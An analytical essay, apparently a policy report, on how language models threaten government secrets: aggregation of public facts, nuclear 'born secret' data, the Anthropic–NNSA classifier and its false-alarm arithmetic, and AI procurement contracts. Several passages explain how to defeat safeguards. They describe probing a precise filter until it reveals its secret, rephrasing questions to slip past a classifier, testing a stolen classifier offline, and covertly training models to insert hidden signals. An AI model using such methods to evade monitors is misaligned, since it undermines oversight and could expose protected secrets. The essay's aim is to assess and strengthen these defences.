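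In principle, ACME could do better than human reviewers on aggregation. A person can't remember everything the department has released, but software with a full record of past decisions could compare each new document with earlier releases. It would also need a record of what newspapers, companies and foreign governments have published. When the government was considering earlier declassification technology, the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) argued that software can't make the final decision, partly for this reason. Whether disclosure would do harm depends on what is already public, which changes constantly, and on a partly subjective judgement of the threat.

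Even without the underlying documents, a full compilation of classification decisions would show what the department considers secret and often why. The closer ACME comes to being a single reference for the whole department, the more a foreign intelligence service would gain by stealing it.

### The argument for restricting models

Some people may conclude that developers should stop their models from combining sensitive public facts, or that governments should control who can use models that do it well. The argument has three premises:

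1. The pieces are public.
2. A model combines them better than existing tools.
3. The result is reliable enough to act on.

The pieces are often public, which weakens the case for restricting a particular model, because anyone can give them to another developer's model or to one whose weights they have downloaded. Sometimes the crucial piece is unclassified but not public, like the CIA's list of names. Fredman says that intelligence officers assume their adversaries have penetrated every unclassified system. Protecting such a piece would do more good than restricting the model.

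There is strong evidence that models combine pieces more cheaply than existing tools. Lermen and colleagues say that their models use the same signals a skilled investigator would notice, and that the main change is the cost. For a large intelligence service, the lower cost makes little difference to the few targets its best analysts already study. It matters more for the thousands of minor bases, contractors and officials that nobody had time to investigate, and for small states and armed groups with few analysts. The improvement over older software in matching accounts, from 0.1% to 45.1%, is large enough to count as a new ability.

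How reliable a result must be depends on how it will be used. A 50% chance that a facility is at one of two sites is a poor basis for an air strike, but a good reason to point a satellite at both. Large states can check a model's guesses this way, but they gain less from its labour because they already have plenty of analysts. An armed group gains more but has fewer ways to check the answer. It may act anyway, and a wrong answer could then get an uninvolved person killed.

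All three premises are therefore partly true, and the danger is probably greatest from states that have satellites or hackers but too few analysts to direct them. That doesn't mean restricting models would work. A developer can't train a model to avoid a particular secret without learning what it is, and a model that refused to discuss the location of any military unit would also refuse historians, journalists and people who live near a base. Refusing requests to identify a private individual from anonymous posts is easier to justify, because the developer doesn't need to know any secrets to recognise these requests and few people have a good reason to make them.

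### Openness, and testing a release before publication

If restricting models does little, governments may be tempted to restrict the unclassified pieces instead. Klein considers a drastic reduction in disclosure "deeply misguided", because intelligence agencies depend on public trust for their powers. The American government already classifies too much, and officials have said so since the 1950s. Avril Haines, then Director of National Intelligence, said in 2023 that over-classification undermines public trust in the government. Officials may face an inquiry for wrongly releasing a document but usually face no consequences for wrongly withholding one. The mosaic theory adds to this imbalance because cautious officials can cite it as a reason to withhold any document.

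Secrecy about weaknesses also makes them less likely to be fixed. A public report on a faulty rifle may help an enemy, but it pressures the manufacturer to repair the rifle. If the fault stays secret, the enemy may discover it in battle while Congress continues to pay for the weapon.

Language models could make mosaic claims easier to test. Klein proposes that agencies use models to attack their own releases before publishing them. An agency could give a model everything an adversary probably has, ask it about the secret, and then repeat the test with the new document added. The quantity of interest is

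added risk = P(secret | known material + document) − P(secret | known material)

In the site example, the third clue adds about 41 percentage points, so the agency would have good grounds to withhold it. If the same document only repeated the first clue, it would add nothing. The agency would have to run the test on a classified network, with many harmless facts as controls so that a lucky guess did not count as evidence.

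This would answer part of Pozen's criticism, because an agency that wanted to withhold a document would have to identify the inference and show a judge, in private if necessary, that the document makes that inference easier. The Pentagon could still run such a test on the weapons-testing reports. If the reports made the inference easier, the result would support the removal, though it would not settle the legal objection. Otherwise, the Pentagon would have a reason to restore the links.

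A test can't cover models that don't exist yet, but those models will have access to any document published now. An agency can allow some margin by testing with a stronger model than its adversaries are likely to have. If it demands safety against every future model, however, no release will pass, and the agency can use the test to justify withholding almost anything.

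## Nuclear secrets and testing for what may not be revealed

American law can treat nuclear weapons information as secret no matter who produces it, so a language model might create a nuclear secret just by answering a question. This is hard to test for, because only people who know the secrets can recognise a correct answer, and they are not allowed to tell an uncleared developer which answers were correct.

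### Secret from the moment it exists

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which Congress rewrote in 1954, defines Restricted Data as "all data concerning" the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of special nuclear material (mainly plutonium and enriched uranium), or the use of that material to produce energy. The definition excludes only data the government has declassified, so lawyers call Restricted Data "born secret".

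Suppose a student asks a chatbot how warheads work, and the model fills a gap in the public literature with a correct guess. On a literal reading of the Act, the answer is Restricted Data as soon as it appears on the screen, even though nobody leaked it, and the company now has a nuclear secret in its logs on a commercial server. The student has probably committed no crime, since the Act's main penalties for disclosure apply only to people who intend to harm the United States or help a foreign country, or who have reason to believe the data will do so.

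The Department of Energy has been more cautious than the Act's wording requires. Under rules from 1997, it could classify privately generated information only if the secretary or deputy secretary personally made the decision in writing, and it had to publish a notice. In 2001 it classified parts of a uranium enrichment process developed by an Australian company, Silex Systems. Classifying a chatbot's answer would presumably require a similar decision. The notice must not disclose the secret, but it does reveal that a private party has found one.

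### The Progressive case

In early 1979 Howard Morland, a freelance journalist with little scientific training, wrote an article on the hydrogen bomb for *The Progressive*, a political monthly in Wisconsin. He drew on published material, interviews and tours of weapons plants, and he wanted to show that secrecy was keeping the public out of the debate on nuclear weapons. The Department of Energy obtained a draft and asked the magazine not to print it. When the editors refused, the government sued.

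In *United States v. The Progressive*, the government argued that the article contained Restricted Data regardless of where Morland had found it. It conceded that some of the information was already public, but said the danger came from presenting certain concepts together, which is the compilation argument again. Judge Robert Warren thought the article might help a country build a hydrogen bomb sooner, though he did not consider it a do-it-yourself guide, and in March he barred publication while the case continued. He reasoned that a mistaken ruling against the magazine would curtail its freedom of speech, while a mistaken ruling against the government could lead to nuclear war.

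No higher court reviewed that reasoning. In September a Madison newspaper printed a letter by Charles Hansen, a computer programmer who studied nuclear weapons as a hobby. The letter contained much of the same information as Morland's article. The government dropped the case, and the magazine published the article in its November issue.

The case therefore left open whether Congress can make a private person's own idea secret, and whether the constitutional right to free speech protects someone who assembles a nuclear secret from public sources. Chatbots raise questions that Warren did not have to consider, such as whether answering one user counts as publication.

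The lawsuit also confirmed part of what it was meant to hide, because government experts swore that the article contained real secrets. Readers might otherwise have dismissed it as guesswork.

### A student's paper and a laboratory's experiment

Three years earlier, John Aristotle Phillips, a Princeton undergraduate, had tried to show how easily a terrorist could design an atomic bomb. He wrote a design as a term paper, using publicly available documents. His adviser, the physicist Freeman Dyson, gave him an A. Dyson thought the design too sketchy to say whether it would work, and was more disturbed by how quickly a student had collected the information. After the story became public, a Pakistani official tried to obtain a copy.

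The government had already run a more careful test, the Nth Country Experiment, which began in 1964 at the Livermore weapons laboratory in California. The laboratory asked physicists with new doctorates and no weapons experience to design a nuclear explosive from unclassified sources. They could also describe an experiment they wanted to perform, and laboratory staff would calculate the result. By 1967 the physicists had produced a design that the laboratory considered credible. The government classified the report and released a censored version in 2003.

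These cases suggest that a model might produce a nuclear secret even if nobody ever gave it one. The physicists had not been given any either, and a large model has trained on far more physics than they could read. But building a bomb takes more than a design. Neither Phillips nor the Livermore team had to obtain the nuclear material, which is the hardest part for most countries and probably for any terrorist group.

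### Results that the testers may not share

Dyson had a security clearance, so he told Phillips that he could not help with anything beyond what was in the physics libraries. A cleared scientist is not allowed to tell a student whether a particular idea about bomb design is right, because even a "no" would rule out one possibility.

A developer's testers can ask a model hundreds of questions about weapons, but without access to Restricted Data they also can't tell whether an answer reveals a real secret or is confidently made up. Government experts can tell, but if they marked the answers, the marked list would itself reveal secrets. Giving security clearances to a few of the developer's staff helps only a little, because they could not explain the results to uncleared colleagues or build them into software those colleagues maintain.

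The officials can limit what they reveal by reporting less detail. Suppose they ask a model 100 questions and mark each answer right or wrong. The full set of marks could carry up to 100 bits of information about the secrets, one per question. The total score has only 101 possible values, so it can carry at most log2(101), or about 6.7, bits. From the score, the developer learns whether the model is becoming more dangerous, but not which answers were right.

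Repeated scores would weaken this protection if the developer had written the answers, because it could change one answer, resubmit the set and see whether the total changed. The officials therefore need to keep the questions and answers to themselves, and to report scores rarely or in broad bands. The developer then learns that something is wrong but has little idea what to fix.

### What a refusal gives away

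Developers can train a model to refuse dangerous requests or add an output filter, separate software that checks the model's text before the user sees it. The simplest filters look for words or numbers on a list. Others use a classifier and may also check the user's request.

A precise filter can reveal the secret it protects. Suppose a secret quantity has 1,000 possible values and the filter blocks only the correct one. A user can write a program that asks the model to repeat each value in turn until one is blocked. That value is the secret, and finding it takes about 500 attempts on average. This works even if the model itself doesn't contain the secret, because the filter does.

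To reveal nothing, the filter has to treat right and wrong values alike, which means blocking all 1,000. Such a filter doesn't need to contain the correct value, so an uncleared company can build it and nobody gains much by stealing it. However, it also blocks wrong answers, and probably many harmless discussions of the same subject.

Broad filters can still fail when a user spreads a question over several conversations, or persuades the model to disguise its answer, as in the attacks on Gemini.

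### Cleared testing and the nuclear classifier

Anthropic found a partial solution with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the agency within the Department of Energy that maintains the American nuclear arsenal. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 dates their formal partnership to February 2024. According to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024), the agency began "red-teaming" Claude 3 Sonnet that April, with experts trying to make its safeguards fail. The tests took place in a top secret environment, where Anthropic believed no leading model had run before. The pilot was due to last until February 2025 and to include the newer Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

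This arrangement lets people who know the secrets ask the model a classified question, compare the answer with what they know and keep the record on their own network. Anthropic receives only high-level metrics and guidance and does not publish the results.

After a year of testing, the two organisations began to build a classifier, which they announced on 21 August 2025. Anthropic's *Nuclear safeguards for AI* describes the process:

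1. Drawing on its tests, the NNSA compiled a list of indicators that distinguish worrying conversations about weapons from harmless ones about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. It wrote the list at a classification level that allowed it to share the list with Anthropic.
2. Anthropic's staff turned the list into a classifier.
3. They used example prompts from the NNSA to generate hundreds of artificial ones, some worrying and some harmless, and ran the classifier on them.
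4. The NNSA checked the labels. Anthropic then adjusted the classifier and repeated the process.

The indicators describe worrying conversations, so the classifier can flag a question without containing the answer. Using artificial prompts also meant that Anthropic did not have to show the government its users' conversations. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* reports that there were more than 300 of these prompts.

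The classifier caught 94.8% of the worrying prompts and flagged none of the harmless ones. Overall, 96.2% of its labels were right. Since all the errors were missed worrying prompts, these figures also show how the test was made up. If s is the share of worrying prompts, then

0.052 × s = 0.038

so s is about 73%. In a test of 300 prompts, that would be about 219 worrying ones, of which the classifier missed 11, and only about 81 harmless ones.

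Eighty-one harmless prompts are too few to establish a low false-alarm rate. A classifier that wrongly flagged 3% of harmless prompts would have about an 8% chance of flagging none of 81. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.1%, Anthropic would need about 3,000 harmless prompts without one false alarm. Those prompts would also have to resemble real conversations and be separate from the ones used to improve the classifier.

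### A thousand false alarms for each true one

Small error rates matter because worrying conversations are rare. If b is the share of messages that are of real concern, d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate, then the chance that a flagged message is of real concern is

P(concern | flag) = d × b / (d × b + f × (1 − b))

Suppose one message in a million is of concern and the classifier wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest. Both figures are invented, but the detection rate below is Anthropic's.

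| | In a test of 300 prompts | In 10 million real messages |
|---|---|---|
| Of concern | 219 | 10 |
| Of concern and flagged | 208 | 9 or 10 |
| Harmless | 81 | 9,999,990 |
| Harmless but flagged | 0 | About 10,000 |

Roughly 0.1% of flagged messages are of real concern. If the software blocks every flagged message, it will refuse about 10,000 harmless requests to stop nine or ten dangerous ones. If it sends them to staff instead, staff will have to read about 1,000 innocent people's messages for each dangerous one.

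The real false alarm rate across all messages may be much lower than 0.1%, because most messages have nothing to do with nuclear physics. But the false alarms will fall mostly on students, historians, reactor engineers and journalists, who discuss the subject for good reasons, and the rate for them could be far above the average.

A further check can remove most of the false alarms. If it clears 99% of them and keeps 95% of the true ones, the ratio of false alarms to true ones falls from about 1,000 to one to about 11 to one. This works only if the check doesn't repeat the classifier's mistakes. Anthropic reports that when events in the Middle East drew attention to nuclear weapons, the classifier flagged some users' conversations that were only about the news. A system that summarises several flagged conversations together then identified them as harmless.

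Looking at several conversations also helps with the 5.2% of worrying prompts that the classifier missed. If someone rephrases a forbidden question ten times and the classifier's mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one version gets past it is 1 − 0.948^10, or about 41%. But the chance that all ten do is practically zero, so a company that watches for repeated attempts from one account will probably notice them, though perhaps after the user has an answer.

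### What has happened since the launch

Anthropic at first ran the classifier as an experiment on a percentage of Claude's traffic. Its announcement describes monitoring for misuse and doesn't promise that the classifier will block an answer before the user reads it. The company reported that the classifier worked well on real conversations and caught deliberately worrying prompts from its own red-teamers, who did not know it was running. The announcement gives no detection or false-alarm rate for real traffic, and the red-teamers' prompts provide little evidence of how well the classifier would catch a careful spy.

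Public sources do not show that another developer has adopted the classifier. Anthropic said it would share its approach with the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, and told FedScoop that other companies could easily implement it. The forum now has a group on nuclear risks, but it warns in *AI-Nuclear Workstream* that publications on the subject could be hazardous and promises to release material only after expert review. A company might therefore be using something similar without announcing it.

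Anthropic's reports now give nuclear risk less space. The February 2026 system card for Opus 4.6 has a short section on it, which explains that the company does not test its models for nuclear risks itself and relies on the NNSA. Two months later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview had sections on chemical and biological weapons but none on nuclear ones. It mentions that outside testers, including government organisations, examined the model for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. The company had just rewritten its safety policy, and GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* describes commitments tied to thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. Readers of the Mythos Preview card learn less about tests for nuclear risks, though the missing section doesn't mean that the tests have stopped.

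The tests also depend on good relations between a company and the government. In March 2026, after President Trump ordered agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA* (Salem, 2026) reported, citing an NNSA spokesperson, that the Department of Energy was reviewing all its contracts with the company and uses of its technology. In June, *They screwed us* (Axios, 2026) reported that relations had improved after the Pentagon dispute, with the White House taking the lead, but that a new clash had taken Anthropic's models offline. Public reporting does not show what happened to the nuclear partnership. If it lapsed, Anthropic could keep running the old classifier, but nobody with access to the secrets would be checking what newer models can produce.

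### Whether the filter addresses a real danger

Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group often critical of the AI industry, has a background in nuclear safety. AI Now Institute's *Anthropic Has a Plan to Keep Its AI From Building a Nuclear* reports that she considers Anthropic's promise both a magic trick and security theatre. She argues that a model is only as good as its training data, so if Claude never had access to nuclear secrets, the classifier has nothing to protect.

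Her argument is strongest against the idea that the classifier has been shown to prevent anything. If a model can't give useful help with a weapon, a filter will appear to work perfectly however badly it is designed. Outsiders can't tell whether Claude could give such help, because the results that would show this are secret. A company may also benefit commercially if its product seems powerful enough to need a nuclear safeguard.

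But a model without secret training data may still produce a secret. The Livermore physicists had no secret data, and the experiments on reconstruction found that models can infer facts that no training document states. A developer also can't be sure that its training data contain no secrets. During the *Progressive* case, a researcher found weapons reports on the open shelves of the Los Alamos laboratory's library. Officials had declassified them by mistake. Other documents declassified by mistake may have reached the web, and a developer without a clearance would not recognise them.

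The same history supports a different objection. If physicists could produce a credible design in the 1960s from unclassified sources, a chatbot that explains the same physics adds little, and the need for nuclear material is a far better safeguard than any filter. This seems right for terrorists, who would struggle to get the material. But a model that answers thousands of small technical questions could save time for a government that already has material and engineers. Warren made a similar point about Morland's article.

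Anthropic justifies the classifier as preparation for more capable models. It is sensible to build a filter before models become dangerous, since the NNSA needed a year of testing before it and Anthropic started on this one. The classifier also costs little compared with the harm it might prevent. Still, its value would be easier to judge if the NNSA published a broad finding, such as whether the latest models give more help than a good library.

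Another worry is that such partnerships spread nuclear expertise to private companies. Even an unclassified list of indicators shows a company what government experts look for, and a collection of such lists might reveal more than any one of them. Each developer that adopts the classifier gives spies another place to steal it from. Someone with a stolen copy could test questions on it in private until they found wording it missed.

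In this case the NNSA chose what to disclose and withheld the answers. The alternatives also have serious drawbacks. If the government ran the classifier, it would have to read private conversations. If companies built filters without expert help, they would probably block too much harmless physics and miss things that only a weapons designer would notice.

Companies may acquire more sensitive knowledge through their other nuclear work. *Fission for Algorithms* (Guerra and Khlaaf, 2025) examines the use of generative AI in licensing nuclear plants and the risks this poses for safeguards and proliferation. A developer that wants its model to do licensing work well has a reason to train it on detailed technical documents. The more it does so, the less it can rely on Khlaaf's premise that the model contains no secrets.

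### Secrets with no fixed subject

The classifier works on nuclear weapons because the subject has its own vocabulary, changes slowly and rarely comes up in ordinary conversation. A filter can apply extra scrutiny to the whole subject without making the model useless for most people. The same approach might work for other specialised technologies, such as methods of making submarines quieter.

The names of agents have none of these advantages. They are ordinary names that can appear in a question about a hotel booking, a company's directors or a school reunion. The government can't replace the list with indicators that are safe to share, because the names have no common feature to describe. A filter that contained the list would be extremely valuable to a foreign intelligence service, and one that blocked only those names would reveal them to anyone who entered every name in the local telephone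 directory and noted which were blocked.

Developers could instead have the model refuse every question about whether a private individual works for an intelligence service. The aim is that

P(refusal | agent) = P(refusal | not an agent)

so that a refusal reveals nothing about the person. The CIA has used this method since the 1970s, when a journalist requested records about the *Glomar Explorer*, a ship the agency had used to raise part of a sunken Soviet submarine. The agency replied that it could neither confirm nor deny that the records existed. Such an answer protects a secret only if the agency also gives it when there is nothing to hide. A model that says "no" about most people and declines to answer about a few has identified the few.

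A developer without a security clearance can build a uniform refusal, because it doesn't require a list of secrets. But the refusal covers only direct questions. If a model trained on an agency's files names an informant while explaining a payment, nothing in the user's question triggers the refusal, and the name looks harmless to a classifier.

The NNSA's testing method would work better for agents' names than its classifier would. Officials who already know the names could question a copy of the model on a classified network, use invented names as controls and give the developer a single score without explaining what the model got right. They would have to protect the test records as carefully as the agents' files, because even the questions would contain the names.

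## Contracts: what developers promise and what agencies can check

An agency that uses a commercial model can't watch the developer's servers or read its training data, so it relies partly on a contract. The contract can forbid misuse of data that technical measures would not prevent, and require the developer to report its mistakes. These terms are much more useful if the agency can find out when the developer breaks them.

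Most of the published terms concern unclassified government data. The terms for classified networks are largely secret.

### What a contract can promise

No single promise covers everything that may happen when an agency uses a hosted model. Suppose a logistics officer asks one which ports can take a particular ship. The question goes to a cloud company's server. Software there may log it, a safety classifier may flag it, and an engineer may read it to find out why it was flagged. If the officer rates the answer, the developer may want to use the rating to improve its next model.

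| Promise | What the developer agrees to do | What the promise leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| No training | Keep the agency's data out of the training of its models | Logs, and what staff have read |
| Limited retention | Delete questions, files and answers after a set time | Anything that happened to them before then |
| Ownership of fine-tuned weights | Treat a model fine-tuned on the agency's data as the agency's property | Whether the agency can run the model without the developer |
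| Isolation | Keep the agency's data apart from other customers' data | Disclosure between the agency's own users |
| Cleared staff | Let only people with clearances handle the data | Whether each of them needs to see it |
| Notice of spills | Tell the agency quickly when data reaches the wrong place | Spills that nobody notices |
| Audit | Let the agency or an inspector check its work | Whatever the inspector may not examine |
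| Deletion at the end | Destroy the data when the contract ends | Information that has already entered another model's weights |

Ownership is complicated because fine-tuned weights combine the developer's model with what it learned from the agency's data. If the agency owns the fine-tuned version but its licence for the original ends with the contract, it may have no right to run the model it owns. An adapter is easier to separate from the original, but the agency can't use it without the original.

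### The White House memo and its exclusions

The White House Office of Management and Budget sets purchasing policy for federal agencies. Its memorandum M-25-22, *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (Vought, 2025), directs agencies to make sure their contracts "permanently prohibit" vendors from using an agency's non-public data, or the answers a model gives it, to further train publicly or commercially available AI without the agency's explicit consent. Vendors may keep agency data only when reasonably necessary for the contract. The memo covers contracts from solicitations issued on or after 30 September 2025, and renewals after that date.

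The ban allows a vendor to train a private model for one agency, because such a model is neither public nor on sale. An agency that wants fine-tuning needs this exception, but its contract must then state who owns the fine-tuned model and who may keep a copy.

The memo also requires contracts to let agencies test and monitor a system regularly, for example every quarter, using test data that the vendor should not be able to see. If the vendor runs the tests, its results must be detailed enough for someone else to verify or reproduce them where practicable. An agency could use these rights to look for leaks as well as poor performance. With a hosted model, however, the test questions pass through the vendor's servers, so they stay secret only if the vendor's staff don't read the logs.

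The memo doesn't apply to the intelligence agencies, or to AI bought as a component of a national security system. Federal law defines such systems to include any that must be protected at all times under the procedures for classified information, along with many systems for intelligence, military command and weapons. The memo therefore doesn't cover the networks where a leak would do the most harm, though it can cover the Pentagon's purchases for routine unclassified work. It also excludes AI that a contractor chooses to use incidentally and common commercial products with some AI in them, such as a word processor that suggests text.

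The Committee on National Security Systems, an interagency body, sets security standards for the excluded systems, and the Director of National Intelligence issues directives to the intelligence agencies. In October 2024 the Biden administration published a framework for AI in national security systems, but it dealt mainly with which uses to ban or restrict. What a developer may do with classified data depends largely on the security rules for cleared contractors and the individual contract.

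### The GSA clause

The General Services Administration (GSA) negotiates contracts that other federal agencies can order from. In 2026 it wrote a standard clause, 552.239-7001, on government data in AI systems, which went through two public drafts.

The March draft, GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), contained most of the promises in the table. Contractors could not use government data to train or otherwise improve AI models, or to inform their own business decisions. They had to keep it logically separate from other customers' data and limit human access to what was strictly necessary. They also had to log each instance of human access and let the government see the log. The government would own any model customised for it. When the contract ended, the contractor had to delete the data, the custom models and every backup, and certify in writing that it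 had done so.

The draft also required contractors to report a confirmed or suspected incident within 72 hours, send daily updates, and keep the relevant logs for at least 90 days. These rules are sensible for unclassified data but would work badly for a classified spill, and the draft had no separate procedure for one. Contractors had to file the report through an online form run by CISA and identify the affected data, and a careless description of a secret could cause another spill. The preserved logs would also contain copies of the secret, so security staff would have to lock up copies they would normally delete.

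Another provision required the system to record how it reached an answer, including links to the documents it retrieved and relevant excerpts. This record would help an agency discover that a search program had ignored someone's permissions. It would also contain sensitive excerpts, so it would need the same permission checks as the original files.

GSA published a revised draft on 17 June. *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026) compares it with the March version and finds that GSA kept the core promises on training, segregation, deletion and incident reports. GSA dropped a provision that had barred a system from refusing requests because of the developer's own policies. Some refusals protect secrets, so under the March wording a contractor might have breached its contract by supplying a model that declined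 to say whether a named person worked for an intelligence service.

The June draft also made audits harder. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) notes that it did not require contractors to disclose source code, model weights or trade secrets. Companies have good reason to guard their weights, their most valuable property, but an inspector with the weights can search for memorised text much more thoroughly than one who can only query the model.

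GSA announced the final version on 28 September, and it took effect on 19 October, according to Covington, a law firm. GSA issued it as a class deviation, a change to its purchasing rules that it can make before formal rulemaking. That process is still to come. *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, an alert from the law firm Wiley Rein, reports that GSA scheduled the clause to enter its Multiple Award Schedule, a large set of standing contracts, on 6 November. The main changes were:

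| | March draft | June draft | Final clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| When it applies | Contracts for AI capabilities | When a language model processes government data, except in common commercial products or for incidental use | When the government buys a product with a language model as a material feature and the model handles government data |
| Which suppliers it reaches | Any firm that provides, operates or licenses the AI | Developers, operators, integrators and service providers, under separate clauses | Subcontractors that handle government data |
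| The main contractor's duty | Responsibility for its suppliers' compliance | "Due diligence" in choosing suppliers | "Best efforts" to vet them, and responsibility for carrying out the clause |
| Limit on liability for decommissioning costs | None | A percentage that the contracting officer sets in advance | 25% of the affected order |

*GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) lists no change to the ban on training. The final clause expressly covers AI-enabled document and productivity tools, which partly closes the gap for word processors. The clause also overrides a company's standard terms of service. Without that rule, a developer could give itself new rights over an agency's data by updating its terms online.

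But the clause no longer applies when a contractor uses AI only on its internal systems, unless the contracting officer decides otherwise. For example, a consultant might paste an agency's planning documents into the consultancy's own chatbot to help write a report. The text could leak just as it could if the agency had entered it. Pullin and colleagues thought the June draft might cover this kind of use. Under the final version, the agency would have to rely on the confidentiality terms elsewhere in its contract.

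### What usage records reveal

A developer can learn a lot about an agency from its usage records, without reading any of its documents. If an office that normally asks 200 questions a day sends 5,000 on a Sunday night, mostly in one regional language, the developer can guess that something is happening where that language is spoken.

The March draft let contractors treat technical data such as token counts as their own, as long as the data contained no "government usage context", a term it did not define. The final clause defines the term as records that exist because the government used the model and that either reveal how the government works or support a material inference about its non-public activities. Records count even if they support the inference only in combination, which is essentially the compilation rule written into a contract.

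Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law specialist at George Washington University, had proposed a similar test in July. She told Will (2026), in *‘Hallelujah’*, that the definition helps to clarify the line between protecting sensitive information and making the product worse or driving vendors away. Companies need some usage records to send bills, plan capacity and detect attacks, but they may not recognise a revealing pattern. Only the agency may know that the Sunday night questions came before a raid, so restricting who can see detailed records would be safer than asking the company to pick out the sensitive ones.

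### Industry's objections and the government's reasons

Companies objected most strongly to how far the clause extended down the supply chain. Pullin and colleagues note that contractors would have been responsible for AI providers that had no contract with the government and might not know they were supporting a government contract. A small consultancy that resells access to a large developer's model has little power to change the developer's terms. PSC (2026), a contractors' trade group, called the June obligations unworkable for developers of open-weight models, because anyone can download those models without telling the developer.

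Nvidia argued that obligations should "follow the data, not the model's authorship", and GSA's final clause largely does this. I think this is the right rule for preventing leaks. A cloud host might receive an agency's questions, so binding the host protects data. If the agency runs a downloaded model on its own servers, the developer never receives those questions, so binding the developer mostly creates paperwork.

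The government looked at developers as well mainly because of concerns about foreign control. GSA asked companies whether its June draft dealt adequately with changes to a model that could covertly affect government data. For example, a developer could train a model to insert a hidden signal in its answers. The final clause relaxes the foreign-control requirements for models whose code, training data and weights are all public, but not for models whose weights alone are public. This distinction is reasonable, although hidden behaviour in a model is difficult to find even with all the training data.

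The other objection concerned cost and access. BSA, a software industry group, warned that the draft would limit the government's access to the newest AI products. Palantir, whose software includes commercial models, wanted GSA to withdraw the rule. The argument has some force, because officials with poor tools at work have a reason to use better ones at home. It is less convincing against the ban on training, because developers already offer similar promises to business customers.

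GSA says it revised the clause to reduce duplicate burdens and make it commercially workable. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, told Will that the final terms were a stronger foundation for protecting government data than the drafts. The Alliance for Digital Innovation, an industry group, said several areas could still keep technology companies out of the federal market.

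### The Pentagon's July 2025 contracts

In July 2025 the Pentagon signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI to build prototypes for military use. The Intercept, a news organisation, sued for the records and obtained more than 400 pages, many heavily redacted. Its article *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* describes an information-sharing provision in all four contracts.

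Under this provision, the companies brief the Pentagon on how their models perform and where the technology is going. The Pentagon may give the companies test data for military uses, briefings on operational missions and threats, and its plans for adopting AI. One stated purpose of the briefings is to "inform development / release of technologies". The contracts also mention refining the companies' models repeatedly for work such as intelligence analysis and cybersecurity.

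A ban on training would cover only part of this exchange. Suppose an engineer learns in a briefing that analysts struggle with intercepted messages in a particular dialect, and the company then buys more text in that dialect for its commercial model. No government data has entered the training set, but the company's choice of data reflects a military priority. The engineer's duty of secrecy still applies, though it would be hard to show what prompted the purchase.

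Sharing test data poses a more direct risk, because a company could use the Pentagon's questions to decide which version of a commercial model to release. The questions would then influence the product even though the model was never trained on them. A contract that prohibits "improving" models with government data, as GSA's draft did, addresses this risk better than one that prohibits only training.

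The companies also agreed to forecast the risks of their own products. Heidy Khlaaf told The Intercept that relying on companies to report such risks creates a conflict of interest. Contracts that protect data have the same weakness, since the company that might have misused the data is usually the one best placed to discover the misuse.

### Which OpenAI contract is final

Even the wording of the contracts is uncertain. One document the Pentagon released, labelled P00003, describes "OpenAI Mission Models" with "minimal refusal rates". The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* reports that a Justice Department lawyer first confirmed this was the signed version, then withdrew the confirmation hours later, after The Intercept had contacted OpenAI.

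OpenAI says the document was an earlier draft, that it rejected the phrase, and that the final contract does not contain it. The government's lawyer later agreed it was not the final version and promised to provide the correct one but gave no date. The Intercept had asked only for final contracts, and none of the released documents was marked as a draft. A separate paper shows that OpenAI and the government signed some version of P00003 on 6 February 2026.

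OpenAI's denial is specific and the Pentagon supports it, so the phrase probably isn't in the signed contract. Still, outsiders can verify little. If government lawyers can't readily tell which document is in force, someone reading the released pages can't be confident about the contract's data terms either.

An amendment dated 27 February extended the agreement to classified networks. It provides for OpenAI engineers to work alongside military staff, including at combatant commands. The government redacted all of a section called "System Oversight" and the text under a heading about testing and refining the mission models. Because of the second redaction, readers cannot tell whether "refinement" includes training on classified data, which matters a great deal for secrecy.

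### What OpenAI has published

OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), posted on 28 February and updated on 2 March, quotes parts of the classified agreement that cover surveillance, weapons and decisions that need human approval. The quoted parts do not mention training, retention, deletion or who owns a refined model, though the full contract may well cover them.

Three of the arrangements in the post affect data. OpenAI supplies its models only through the cloud, so it doesn't hand over weights for use on separate devices. It keeps control of the safety software, including classifiers that check how the military uses the models. Its engineers and safety researchers on the project have security clearances.

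These arrangements give OpenAI a way to notice misuse, but they expose more of the military's work to the company. A classifier has to process a conversation to check it, and a researcher may have to read the conversations it flags. A clearance alone doesn't give the researcher need-to-know for the operation being discussed. According to the post, these researchers will help improve systems over time. If they use what they learn to improve OpenAI's commercial classifier, some information could leave the classified network with them, even if they take no documents.

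The remedy in the post is also of limited use to the government. OpenAI says it could terminate the contract if the Pentagon violated it, but the post doesn't describe what the Pentagon could do if OpenAI misused data. Ending the contract would not bring the data back. According to the March update, Pentagon intelligence agencies such as the NSA would need a separate agreement, so these terms don't cover some of the most sensitive material.

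Even less is known about the classified-network agreements that the Pentagon made with eight companies in May 2026, because public accounts don't give the terms on training, retention or deletion. The companies may have accepted different terms, so a secret that is safe with one supplier could be at greater risk when the Pentagon moves the same work to another.

### Rules that bind cleared contractors anyway

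A contractor that handles classified information must follow federal security rules even if its contract doesn't mention AI. Part 117 of Title 32 of the Code of Federal Regulations requires the company to obtain a facility clearance, which includes a check for foreign ownership and influence. Its staff must have personal clearances and a need to know the information. The government must approve each computer system before it processes classified information, and the company must report any loss or suspected compromise of that information.

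Before a contractor gives classified information to a subcontractor, it must confirm that the subcontractor has the necessary clearance. A cloud company therefore can't host a classified model simply because the developer trusts it. This requirement is stricter than GSA's "best efforts" standard.

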